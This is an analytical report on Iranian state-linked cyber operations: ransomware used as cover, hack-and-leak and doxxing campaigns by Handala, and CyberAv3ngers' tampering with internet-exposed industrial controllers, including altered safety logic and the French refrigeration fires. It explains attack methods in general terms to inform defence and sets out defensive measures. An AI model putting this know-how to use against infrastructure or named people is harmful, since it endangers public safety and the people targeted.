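In February 2025 someone began advertising a ransomware service called Pay2Key.I2P on Russian-language criminal forums. Morphisec's *Pay2Key's Resurgence* describes a polished operation with a dashboard, a calculator for expected earnings and no joining fee. The ransomware was a version of Mimic, which criminals were already using. Affiliates kept 70 per cent of each ransom, but after the June 2025 war the operators offered 80 per cent for attacks on Iran's enemies, mainly the United States and Israel.

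The better rate cuts the operators' own share of a $100,000 ransom from $30,000 to $20,000, so they would give up a third of their income to encourage such attacks. This is weak evidence of political motives, because 80 per cent is a common rate among ransomware gangs and Beazley Security describes it as the service's general rate from July. The operators may have been matching their competitors and presenting it as loyalty to Iran.

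A counter on Pay2Key.I2P's own website showed that the group had collected more than $4 million from over 50 victims in four months, a figure that reports often repeat. The website later gave a total of $8 million and up to 170 victims. The first total works out at about $80,000 per ransom, which is plausible, but a service that is recruiting affiliates has an incentive to exaggerate.

The operators' later behaviour gives another reason for doubt. In October 2025 a forum user offered the whole operation for 0.15 bitcoin, then about $17,000, and the group's presumed account on X soon made a similar offer. By the group's own figures, its share of four months' ransoms would have been around $1 million. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company Halcyon, thinks the sale was probably a smokescreen, according to The Record's *Iran-linked ransomware gang targeted US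 healthcare org amid military conflict*. The group may also have earned much less than it claimed.

Whether the same people ran Pay2Key in 2020 and 2025 is uncertain. Morphisec's researchers won the operator's trust and got information linking the two versions, but a new owner might also claim a well-known name. If the sale went through, the current owners could be different again.

### Cases around the 2026 war

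In late February 2026, Pay2Key ransomware hit an American healthcare organisation. The hackers controlled an administrator's account for about a week before doing anything significant with it. They then collected passwords, looked for backup systems, and encrypted the whole network within three hours. They must have broken in before the war began on 28 February, so the intrusion did not begin as retaliation for the strikes.

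Beazley Security investigated and found no sign that the hackers had stolen data, but the hackers had erased logs that might have shown it. Beazley and Halcyon think the group does not always put money ahead of destruction. But the malware protected its keys the way criminal ransomware usually does, and in the ransom note the hackers offered to decrypt up to three small files to prove they could. They seem to have kept the ability to restore the data, which they would not need if they only wanted to destroy it. Kaiser asked whether the group was just trying to make money in the chaos.

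MuddyWater's use of the Chaos brand is a better example of ransomware as cover. Chaos is a real gang that mostly attacks American companies. In an intrusion in early 2026, hackers contacted employees on Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens, type their passwords into text files and add the hackers' devices to their multi-factor authentication. The hackers copied data, installed remote-access tools and emailed a ransom demand, but they never encrypted anything. In a second email they told staff to look for a note on their desktops, but Rapid7 searched every machine and found none. The stolen files later appeared on the Chaos leak site, and the victim confirmed that they were genuine.

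Rapid7 attributes this to MuddyWater with moderate confidence. Other researchers had linked MuddyWater to both the digital certificate used to sign the malware and a server that controlled it. This is stronger evidence than the hackers' behaviour, which would not justify the attribution alone because Chaos affiliates also trick employees into granting remote access. Criminals trade certificates, so a shared supplier is possible, but the two links together make coincidence less likely. The listing on the real leak site also suggests that the hackers had some arrangement with Chaos and were not just borrowing its name.

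MuddyWater may have switched to Chaos because an earlier disguise had failed. In late 2025 researchers linked MuddyWater to an attack on an Israeli organisation under the name of another gang, Qilin, and then publicly tied that attack to the MOIS. *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage* (Palmer, 2026) cites the security company NCC Group, which found that several Iranian groups have used criminals' tools and servers this year. One worked with Russian criminals to install spying software sold on the dark web. The name of the ransomware is also poor evidence of who is using it. During the June 2025 war, Health-ISAC (2025), which shares threat warnings among hospitals, reported that an Iranian persona called APTiran was reusing ransomware from the LockBit and ALPHV gangs.

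| Attack | Money demanded | Could the attackers restore the data? | Political message | Stolen data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay2Key, Israel, 2020 | 7–9 bitcoins | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Moses Staff, Israel, 2021 | None | Never offered | Yes | Yes |
| Albania, 2022 | No sum reported | Not what they wiped | Yes | Yes |
| DarkBit, Technion, 2023 | 80 bitcoins | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
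| "Chaos", early 2026 | Yes, sum not public | Nothing encrypted | None reported | Yes |
| Pay2Key, US healthcare, 2026 | Yes, sum not public | Apparently | None reported | No theft found |

### State policy, private income or cover

The 2024 advisory is the best evidence that Pioneer Kitten sells access for its own benefit. The FBI judged that the ransomware work was "likely not sanctioned" by the Iranian government, because the hackers had worried about officials monitoring their cryptocurrency. The group's spying in Israel, Azerbaijan and the American defence sector, however, looks like work for the state.

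Other cases also suggest private greed. In September 2022 the United States charged three Iranians with extorting hundreds of victims, including a domestic-violence shelter in Pennsylvania that paid $13,000. The Treasury tied them to companies that worked for the IRGC, but a Justice Department official said they had acted for their own gain and that some victims were in Iran. The Treasury made a similar accusation in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* about a MOIS-directed group that it sanctioned in August 2026. Some members allegedly put their own profits ahead of the ministry's work, and two stole data from an Iranian telecoms company. *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) reports that American prosecutors had charged four of the group's members the week before the sanctions.

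It is harder to tell whether officials tolerate hackers earning money from ransomware. The U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange for Terror Finance* says that Nobitex handled transactions for ransomware hackers affiliated with the IRGC and reportedly helped the government monitor the exchange's customers. If both statements are true, officials could have seen some of the money and allowed it, but they may not have looked, or the hackers may have disguised its source. A government under sanctions would have a reason to tolerate the practice, since it could pay hackers less if they had a second income.

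The case for state policy is strongest for the 2020 Pay2Key campaign and less clear for the 2025 service. The service's operator told Morphisec's researchers that it was anonymous enough for people to attack Iran's enemies without breaking the ceasefire. That sounds like official deniability, but the operator was also pitching the service to a possible affiliate. F6, a Russian security company, reported Pay2Key attacks on small Russian businesses, which would be odd targets for a state that depends on Russian support. Kaiser's description of a government operation "that's also making money on the side" probably roughly fits Pioneer Kitten. MuddyWater seems to have used ransomware as cover, since it stole data and prepared to stay in its victims' networks, and there is little sign that it cared about being paid.

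### What this means for a victim

If the attack is sabotage, payment will probably achieve nothing, because the attackers may be unable or unwilling to restore the files and may publish them anyway. If the ransom demand is cover for spying, paying might delay a leak, but the spies would still have the data and perhaps a way back in. Payment is most likely to work when a criminal affiliate has bought access from Iranians, because the affiliate wants later victims to pay too. In that case, the victim would unknowingly send part of the money to Iran.

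The attackers' motive makes little difference to an American victim's legal position. The IRGC and the MOIS are both under sanctions, and the broader American embargo on Iran generally forbids payments to people living there, including freelancers. The Treasury office that enforces sanctions can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it didn't know who was behind the attack. JD Supra summarises earlier official guidance that applies the same standard to firms that help victims pay, such as negotiators and insurers. Foreign organisations face some risk too, because American law forbids them to cause a US person to break the sanctions, for example by paying through an American insurer.

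Arete, a company that handles ransomware cases, notes that Pioneer Kitten's partnerships make it harder to judge whether a payment is linked to a sanctioned party. If the affiliate doesn't know that its partner is Iranian, the victim can't find out by asking the gang. The FBI has published some of the group's bitcoin addresses and messaging identifiers. A match with any of these is a strong reason not to pay, but the lack of one proves little, since the group can create new addresses for free.

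OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) lists steps that would count in a victim's favour if it turned out to have paid a sanctioned group. These include good security before the attack and a prompt, full report to law enforcement. Early reporting is also sensible because the FBI may recognise the attackers from other cases. Whether or not it pays the ransom, a victim should search for stolen accounts and remote-access tools before restoring its systems, since payment does not remove them.

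## Publishing stolen data to influence and intimidate

Iran's services often publish stolen files without demanding a ransom, to embarrass an enemy or frighten the people named in them. The hacking can be modest, because the contents of one old email account may be enough to make headlines around the world.

### From a stolen file to a news story

A hack-and-leak usually has five stages:

1. The hackers get into an account or server, often with a stolen, guessed or reused password.
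2. They choose the files that will do the most damage. They may also alter some or add invented ones, but a reporter who catches one forgery will doubt everything else.
3. A front persona releases the files with a political message and a promise of more.
4. False social media accounts repeat the claim, so that it seems to be attracting public interest.
5. Journalists report the leak and the victim has to respond, which gives them a second story.

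Hackers exaggerate their breaches because they can make a claim in seconds, while the victim may need weeks to check it. Until then, a company can truthfully say only that it is investigating, which many readers will take as a partial admission. A few genuine files also make a much larger claim believable. DomainTools Investigations' *Handala* (2026) describes how Handala, a persona used by Iran's intelligence ministry, presents small sets of data as huge breaches and access to one account as control of a whole organisation.

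DomainTools Investigations also argues that a perceived breach often has the same effects as a confirmed one. A false claim may attract the same headlines and take staff as many hours to investigate, but it could not have stopped Stryker's factories.

### The Trump campaign's emails

Around May 2024, IRGC hackers who had spent several years breaking into former American officials' accounts began targeting people on Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* alleges that they got into several personal accounts and stole campaign documents and emails. According to Just Security's summary of the indictment, they used the same kind of fake login page as in the phishing of academics.

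Microsoft's *Iran Targeting 2024 US Election* (2024) reports that in June the hackers took over the email account of a former senior adviser and used it to write to a high-ranking campaign official. The email contained a link that passed through a web address the hackers controlled before opening the genuine site, so the official would have seen the page he expected. Microsoft did not name the adviser, but he was probably Roger Stone, whom the company had warned about a break-in to his Hotmail account.

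The hackers first offered the material to Trump's opponents. On 27 June they emailed an extract to two people they believed worked for Joe Biden's campaign, and on 3 July they wrote to a third. Nobody replied, and the campaign later said that staff had thought the messages were phishing.

On 22 July someone calling himself "Robert" began emailing Politico from an AOL account. He sent a 271-page campaign report on the weaknesses of JD Vance, Trump's running mate, and part of a similar report on Marco Rubio. *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* also received material, and Reuters heard from him in September. None of the four published the reports, although Politico and the *Post* had each confirmed with two people that the documents were genuine.

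Politico's editors thought the documents' origin was more newsworthy than their contents, according to Bauder (2024), in *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won’t print leaked*. Reuters did not consider the material newsworthy. The campaign had compiled the reports from public information, and reporters had already found many of Vance's old criticisms of Trump.

In 2016, by contrast, news organisations eagerly covered emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. WikiLeaks had put those emails online, so an editor who ignored them would have left the story to competitors. Robert's private offers were easier to refuse. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at the investigative news organisation ProPublica, thought the outlets had been too cautious, because the Vance report could have revealed which statements worried the campaign most. He is right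 that a stolen document can be newsworthy, but the Vance report is a weak example because it consisted mostly of public quotations.

The hackers eventually found smaller publishers. On 26 September, the day before the Justice Department announced the charges, the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance report. American Muckrakers, a Democratic political group that had publicly asked Robert to get in touch, began posting campaign emails the same day. *Accused Iranian hackers successfully peddle stolen Trump emails* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, found no sign by late October that the leaks had changed the race. Trump won in November, so the hackers failed if they wanted to keep him out of office.

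Robert told Reuters in May 2025 that he had retired, but he returned after the war that June, L'Orient Today reported. He claimed to have about 100 gigabytes of emails from Trump's associates, said he was organising a sale and asked Reuters to "broadcast this matter". The US cybersecurity agency called the threat a "calculated smear campaign", according to Axios' *Iran-linked hackers threaten to release emails stolen from Trump associates* (2025).

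### Emennet Pasargad's voters, subscribers and screens

Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) found that Iran's election operations had focused more on how elections are run than on winning votes for a candidate. The clearest example is a 2020 campaign by contractors for Emennet Pasargad, the IRGC-linked company also known as Shahid Shushtari.

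American prosecutors allege that the contractors took data on more than 100,000 voters from one state's website. Tens of thousands of voters then received emails in the name of the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, threatening to hurt them if they did not vote for Trump. The contractors also circulated a staged video of someone hacking election websites to create fraudulent ballots. US officials publicly blamed Iran within about two days of the emails.

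In January 2023 the company attacked *Charlie Hebdo*, a French satirical newspaper that had held a cartoon contest mocking Ali Khamenei. A new persona, "Holy Souls", claimed to have data on more than 200,000 customers and offered it for 20 bitcoin, then about $340,000. It released a sample with names and home addresses, which was serious for readers because gunmen had massacred the newspaper's staff in 2015. Microsoft found that fake accounts had spread news of the hack in clumsy French, two of them impersonating a *Charlie Hebdo* editor and a technology executive.

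In November 2026, the French authorities attributed another operation to the same unit. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that during the 2024 Paris Olympics, the unit broke into a French company that managed video screens and tried to display images condemning the participation of Israeli athletes. The break-in was discovered before the images could appear. Investigators traced related material to social media accounts and an Iranian news site, so the unit had probably prepared its publicity in advance.

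### Kash Patel's old files

On 27 March 2026, Handala, a persona named after a Palestinian cartoon character, published photographs and emails from a personal account of Kash Patel, the FBI's director. Eight days earlier, the FBI had announced that it had seized the persona's websites. Handala said it was responding to the seizure and to a $10 million reward for information about its members.

A Justice Department official told Reuters that the leaked material appeared authentic, The Daily Beast reported. It came to about 800 megabytes, according to Gizmodo's *Kash Patel’s Email Account Hacked, Iran-Linked Group Takes Credit*. Fortune (2026) describes more than 300 messages from 2010 to 2019, a résumé and travel documents, although another review dated the emails from about 2011 to 2022. The leak also included photographs of Patel with a cigar and beside an antique car.

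Handala also claimed to have released confidential files from the FBI's systems, according to ThaiCERT's *FBI Confirms Personal Email of Director Kash Patel Compromised by Handala Hackers* (2026). The FBI said the information was old and included nothing from the government, and published descriptions of the files support that. Handala had broken into a private mailbox, but could easily present this as a defeat for the FBI because the mailbox belonged to its director.

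Unlike Robert, Handala could publish everything on its own website without an editor's agreement. Seizing such websites does little to prevent this. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* reports that a group calling itself Handala soon set up a new site. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that the old addresses mattered little because the group could easily move its content.

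### Engineers, soldiers and their families

In November 2025 Handala published a list of Israeli technology and aerospace workers, called them criminals and offered money for more information about them. The security company LevelBlue examined the list in *Handala's Latest Publication Targets Israeli High-Tech Specialists* and concluded that most of it probably came from LinkedIn. Some of the people had left their companies years earlier, and a few had no clear connection to technology. LevelBlue could not trace several others, who may not exist.

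The next month Handala posted the phone numbers, home towns and résumés of ten people in Israel's defence industry and offered $10,000 for information on their whereabouts. Ynet's *Iranian hackers expose personal details of senior Israeli defense-industry employees* notes that these details, too, may have come from public sources.

Handala had better material on Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. On 26 March 2026 it named 28 of the company's engineers in Israel and gave them 48 hours to leave, threatening to make their homes missile targets. In *Lockheed Martin responds to Iran-linked hackers’ 48-hour ultimatum to staff*, Hollingworth reports that the passport scans Handala published appeared genuine and matched senior employees' LinkedIn profiles. Some addresses were out of date. Handala also said it had phoned several engineers and recited their children's names and weekend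 habits. Lockheed Martin said it was aware of the claims but did not confirm a breach or the calls.

Most of Handala's other releases in 2026 concerned soldiers and officials. Israel National News and The Jerusalem Post covered several of them, and Iran's state-run Press TV repeated one claim in *Handala hacker group publishes selfie images of 700 Israeli ‘security’ personnel* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | What Handala claimed | What others established |
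|---|---|---|
| March | It was watching about 190 people linked to Israel's army or government | The Justice Department confirmed that it had posted sensitive personal details and threats |
| 12 May | It had exposed 60 senior officers of Egoz, an Israeli commando unit | The Jerusalem Post found a few dozen veterans and reservists, many with only compulsory service |
| Late May | 69 naval commandos had raided a flotilla bound for Gaza; it offered a $100,000 bounty | Some had served in the unit, but at least two were not officers and nothing showed they took part |
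| September | It had hacked hundreds of phones and taken pictures with their front cameras | No independent confirmation in Press TV's report |
| 6 December | It had private and military documents from Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief | It published family photographs and documents; their source is unclear |

Handala released the Eisenkot material on the day he was expected to announce that he had formed a government. It posted his daughter's passport and driving licence and said it had followed her through Madrid airport. It also suggested that she might suffer the same fate as her brother, who died fighting in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hackers claim access to Eisenkot's private documents, photos* points out that the pictures do not prove that anyone hacked his phone. They could have come from a relative's account or an older leak, but the threat to his daughter would be much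 the same.

### Little persuasion, more fear

Research on political persuasion gives little reason to think that such leaks change many votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans with their survey answers. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian propaganda accounts in 2016 and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure.

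Neither study tested leaks, which can reach many more people through the news. Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues in her book *Cyberwar* (2018) that coverage of the stolen Clinton emails probably helped Trump win. Her claim is plausible but hard to test, because the coverage was so widespread that there is no good comparison group of voters who missed it. Robert's leaks got far less attention, so their effect on votes in 2024 was probably very small.

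Hackers can intimidate people without changing their minds. In *‘There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported’*, Klepper (2026) reports Michael Smith of the security company DigiCert as saying that such attacks show people on another continent that the hackers can still reach them. On 1 March 2026 a Handala email account sent death threats to two people, one in the United States and one abroad. The sender claimed to have given their home addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and offered $250,000 for their murder. The recipients had little way to check whether the cartel was involved, and the Justice Department did not say that it had agreed to anything.

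There is also some evidence of physical danger to the people targeted. Prosecutors say the hackers behind the Trump leak kept access to the email of a former official who was responsible for Middle East policy when Qasem Soleimani died. They allege that the hackers collected the official's travel and hotel details, and in the indictment they connect this to the IRGC's efforts to avenge Soleimani.

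Recorded Future found that in April 2026 Handala began advertising a Telegram service that recruits people in Israel for paid spying and attacks. Israeli prosecutors' account of the couple who filmed a security researcher's home shows how a person's name and photograph can be used to hire others to spy on them. Recorded Future judges that combining these operations very likely increases the danger to the people Handala names. But no public evidence links an attack to one of its lists, and the car fire claimed in April is known mainly from the attackers' videos.

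Inaccurate lists can still put people at risk, since someone looking for a target may not check whether an engineer changed jobs three years ago. The lists also keep circulating. DomainTools Investigations' *MrHex* (2026) describes a group that turned leaks, including some of Handala's, into searchable databases, with 8,059 records labelled as US Army and 38,765 as Israeli police. The group's websites were offline by 20 October, but it had already opened new Telegram channels.

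Employers cannot take back published data, but they can tell the people named in it without waiting to check every claim about the breach. Staff may need help with home security and with removing their addresses from public websites. A company also needs to treat a list of its employees copied from LinkedIn as a threat to them, even if its own network was not breached.

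## Attacks on industrial control systems

CyberAv3ngers, like Handala, is a front persona, but it publicises tampering with pumps, controllers and other industrial equipment, whereas Handala publishes files about people to frighten them. The hackers behind CyberAv3ngers belong to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command. In 2023 they put slogans on the screens of small water utilities. By the end of 2026 France had accused them of overheating refrigeration units at about 700 sites, most of them shops.

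### What a controller does

Many times a second, a programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors, runs its program and switches equipment on or off. At a water tower, for example, the program might start the pump when the water falls below three metres and stop it at eight. A second rule stops the pump and sounds an alarm at nine metres, in case the first rule fails. An operator watches the level on a screen, and an engineer can change the program from a laptop with the manufacturer's software.

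A hacker who gains access to this controller has three main options. He can replace the picture on the operator's screen with a slogan, which hides the water level but may leave the pump running normally. He can change a setting, such as the level at which the pump stops. If he raises it from eight metres to twelve, the second rule still stops the pump at nine. Finally, he can alter the safety logic by removing the second rule, and make the screen show a normal level while the tower overflows.

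Altering safety logic takes the most skill, because the hacker has to understand the program, but simpler attacks can do more harm. The hackers who attacked French shops started fires by changing only a setting.

### Why so many controllers are on the internet

A pump station may be an hour's drive from the nearest engineer, so the utility or its contractor installs a mobile-network modem to check on the station remotely. If the modem gives the station's controller an unprotected public internet address, anyone who finds the address can try to connect.

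IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) cites an April scan by Censys, an internet-scanning company, that found 5,219 devices worldwide identifying themselves as products of Rockwell Automation, an American manufacturer. Many were on mobile networks. CloudSEK, a security company, cites a 2024 figure of more than 40,000 exposed industrial devices of all makes in the United States. Both figures count devices that respond to a scan, and a hacker could not necessarily control all of them.

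Many controllers don't check who is connecting. KELA's *OT Threat Intelligence* (2026) explains that Modbus, a common communication protocol for industrial equipment, has no login, so a device accepts commands from any computer that can reach it. Its designers in the 1970s had little reason to expect outsiders to connect. A newer version checks identities, but the old one remains common.

Some owners may not know their equipment is exposed, because a contractor set up the connection. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Many serve small towns that could hardly afford a security specialist.

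### From default passwords to safety logic

The group's first large campaign abroad targeted controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated 2024) reports that the hackers got into at least 75 devices in the United States between November 2023 and January 2024, including at least 34 at water and wastewater facilities. The devices still had the manufacturer's default password or no password. On 25 November 2023 the hackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, according to Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*.

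CISA found that the hackers replaced the controllers' programs with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the controllers stopped doing their job. They then changed several settings to keep the owners from reconnecting remotely. Most accounts treat this campaign as defacement because the screens also showed a message that any equipment made in Israel was a legal target. The hackers knew the product well enough to prepare a separate file for each model, but they didn't need to know anything about the plants, since an empty program has the same effect everywhere.

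The group then used custom malware called IOCONTROL, which Tenable's *What to Know About CyberAv3ngers* dates to 2024. It runs on small Linux-based devices such as routers, firewalls, controllers and fuel-management systems, and lets the hackers keep access to a device after the first break-in. KELA says it communicates in a format that internet-connected devices normally use, which makes its traffic harder to notice.

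From at least March 2026, Iranian-affiliated hackers disrupted Rockwell controllers at American water, energy and local-government sites. The FBI and its partners named only Rockwell in their first warning, on 7 April. By 22 July they had added Siemens and Schneider Electric, two of the largest European manufacturers. The hackers rented servers outside the United States and ran the manufacturers' programming software on them. They used this software to connect to exposed controllers, copy the programs, and change or delete parts of them.

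At one American victim, the FBI found that the hackers had loaded an altered program that kept the plant's normal functions but overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. It also found that they had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become dangerous without alerting the operators. In the imaginary water tower example, the pump would go on filling the tank, but nothing would stop it at nine metres. The FBI did not name the victim or describe any physical damage there. A few other organisations targeted in the campaign had their operations disrupted and lost money.

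Sources disagree about how the hackers got into the Rockwell controllers. KELA and Tenable say the hackers exploited a flaw, public since 2021 and still unpatched, that lets an attacker connect without a valid login. The FBI describes controllers that their owners had misconfigured, and IOActive notes that the July update reported no new flaw. Both accounts may be true, for different victims. Either way, the hackers did not need a zero-day, and they could not have reached a controller that was off the internet.

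### Eighteen months of preparation

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a study with Siemens' security team, gives the best account of how CyberAv3ngers came to attack several makes of controller. Unit 42 tracked the group's servers from February 2025 to August 2026. It found more than 65, leased from six European hosting companies, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The hackers copied the same Windows installation, with engineering software already on it, from server to server. One server in Switzerland became able to work with another family of industrial equipment each month from March to June 2026.

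The hackers needed no custom malware for this campaign. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) notes that their connections could look like an engineer's ordinary work. A utility that watched only for malware would have missed them.

Unit 42 describes a shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. Its server records are new evidence of preparation, but its claim about altered safety logic comes from CISA, so the two accounts don't independently confirm it. The French government reports that Shahid Kaveh had software for finding and controlling Schneider, Siemens and Rockwell equipment by June 2024. If so, the group could attack all three makes before Unit 42 saw it expand.

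The French finding also helps with attribution. The FBI blamed the 2026 campaign only on an "Iranian-affiliated" group, while Unit 42 blamed CyberAv3ngers. Shahid Kaveh's early interest in the same three manufacturers makes Unit 42's conclusion more likely, but the match is not strong evidence by itself because the brands are so common.

It is less certain who attacked American water systems in July. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* says officials suspected Iran-backed hackers but had not confirmed it. The incidents in Minnesota were part of a larger wave. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked utilities out of their own controllers. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand or tell residents to boil their water. Utilities issue boil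 notices when they can't be sure the water is safe, so a notice doesn't mean that anyone contaminated it. A hundred systems is less than a tenth of one per cent of the national total, but the attackers may have taken the ones that were easiest to find.

### The attack on French refrigeration

During the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, hackers broke into the refrigeration controllers of about 700 sites in France and set the defrost temperatures high. Controllers defrost a refrigerator's cooling coil by periodically stopping the cooling and letting the coil warm up, often with an electric heater, until the ice on it has melted. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), which presents the findings of five French security and intelligence bodies, reports large losses of food and at least 15 fires.

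The French agencies did not explain how the fires began. The obvious explanation is that heaters kept running because the controller would turn them off only at an unusually high temperature. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) describes units stuck in continuous heating and defrosting. About one site in 50 had a fire, so safety devices or differences in equipment probably protected the others.

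The victims included shops in the Casino, Leclerc, Coopérative U, Metro, Carrefour and Intermarché groups, as well as small butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. Some shops had to throw away all their perishable food, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). The hackers also attacked Schneider equipment at small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

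On 9 November the French government blamed the IRGC and named Shahid Kaveh as the unit that carried out the attack. CERT-FR lists four pieces of evidence:

- **Shared servers.** The attackers' servers had also scanned Schneider equipment at small power and water facilities during the same period, with a technique that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April.
- **A familiar tool.** The hackers found the refrigeration controllers with a search engine for internet-connected devices that the unit habitually uses.
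- **Publicity.** CyberbanNews, an online outlet that France ties to the unit, was spreading news of the attack by 13 October.
- **Language.** Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

The servers are the strongest evidence, because they connect the refrigeration attack to a wider search for industrial targets. The link to Shahid Kaveh depends on France's attribution of the earlier scanning, and France has not published the basis for it. Anyone can use the search engine, a propaganda outlet could have picked up the story from the French news, and someone could have planted the Farsi. Together the four items make an Iranian operation likely, and the intelligence services involved may well have more evidence. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said he could confirm the IRGC's responsibility, and prosecutors have requested arrest warrants. Martin reported that Iran had not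 responded publicly by that evening.

In March and April, Shahid Kaveh had already claimed a sabotage campaign against Israeli and American interests that included Israeli refrigeration equipment. *France Is Latest Victim of Iranian Cyber Sabotage First Unleashed on Israel* (Ben Am, 2026) treats the French attack as an extension of that campaign. France was a plausible next target, since the unit had scanned Schneider equipment there in April. According to DomainTools Investigations, quoted in The Hacker News, Iranian-language commentary warned that European infrastructure might suffer if Europeans joined military action against Iran, even indirectly.

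A second wave of attacks began on 2 November. Al-Monitor reported that it hit grocery stores in at least nine other European countries, and Martin later put the total at 11 or more countries. The victims included British meat suppliers and three sites of France's national blood service. France's formal attribution doesn't cover this wave, and Barrot directly mentioned only the attacks on French supermarkets. Press reports that France blamed Iran for the attacks on blood storage therefore go further than the published findings.

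The same hackers probably carried out both waves, since the targets were similar and the waves were only three weeks apart. But another group could have seen from the October attack that the method worked and looked for the same kind of controller.

### How much skill this took

The hackers' method of gaining access has changed little since 2023. They look for equipment that its owners have left reachable from the internet, and choose victims largely by what they find. None of these attacks is known to have required moving from a company's office network into an isolated plant. By contrast, Stuxnet's designers had to reach controllers with no internet connection, and then kept the sabotage hidden for months.

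The hackers have become better at tampering with controllers once they connect. In 2023 they loaded empty programs. In 2026 at least one of them understood a working program well enough to remove its protections and leave the rest running. That takes engineering knowledge, although the hackers could learn much of it from product manuals and have asked ChatGPT about industrial controllers. The FBI described this kind of change in detail at only one victim, so it is unclear whether the group can do it routinely.

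To attack 700 French sites in a night, the hackers had to learn how one kind of refrigeration equipment worked and then repeat the same change many times, probably with software. They would not have needed to study each shop.

Attackers can cause physical damage without understanding much about the system they are attacking. In January 2024, according to KELA, pro-Russian hackers used an exposed remote-login system to make a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. Such groups often change values on a screen without knowing what will happen, and film the result. KELA says some Iranian groups have deeper technical knowledge, and the altered safety logic supports this.

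CyberAv3ngers' own statements are not reliable evidence of its skill. CISA found that the group made both true and false claims about attacks on Israel in September and October 2023, and that several of its claims since 2020 to have broken into Israeli infrastructure were false. Soldiers of Solomon, another of Shahid Kaveh's personas, made the false claim about cameras at the Nevatim air base. The victims' screens showed that the Unitronics campaign was real. The Israeli part of the 2026 campaign is harder to judge from the unit's claim alone.

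There is no reliable count of what share of the claims is true. Defenders should treat each one as unproven until the supposed victim or an investigator confirms it, but silence does not mean that no attack happened. The public learned of the most alarming attack of 2026, on the safety logic, from the FBI.

### The same equipment in data centres

Data centres depend on the same kind of equipment. IOActive notes that companies use Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens controllers in building automation as well as in water and energy, and many chillers, electricity meters and backup batteries can communicate over Modbus.

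| Equipment | What its controllers do | What tampering could cause | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling (chillers, pumps, fans) | Keep water and air at the right temperature | Servers slow down or switch off | Spare cooling units; servers' own temperature limits |
| Power (switchgear, generators, batteries) | Move the building to backup power when the grid fails | An outage, or a backup that fails to start | Duplicate supplies; separate protective devices |
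| Building management (ventilation, alarms, sometimes doors) | Show staff what is happening and adjust equipment | Staff miss a fault or lose control of it | Manual controls; independent alarms |

An attack on cooling would be the closest parallel to the French case, because a hacker might need to change only a temperature setting. A rack of recent AI servers can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 50 household heaters, so it can overheat within minutes if the cooling stops. The servers should switch themselves off before they are badly damaged, but the company would lose computing time and perhaps some unsaved work.

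No Iranian group is publicly known to have tampered with a data centre's controllers. The FBI names water, energy and local government as the affected sectors, and Iran used drones to attack Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Large cloud companies are less likely than small water utilities to leave control equipment exposed to the internet. The risk is probably greater at a university computing centre, or in a rented building where the landlord's contractor maintains the cooling through a modem the tenant doesn't know about. A well-protected data centre may also depend on a poorly protected local utility for its cooling water.

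The first defence is to take controllers off the open internet and make engineers connect through a protected gateway. The FBI also recommends turning the physical switch on Rockwell controllers to "run", which blocks remote changes to the program. That would have helped against the altered safety logic, but it may not stop someone from changing an ordinary setting. For settings that could cause a fire, a separate cut-out that no software can override is safer. Owners also need an offline copy of each controller's program to restore it and to check whether anyone has changed the version in use.

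## Contractors, leaks, indictments and sanctions

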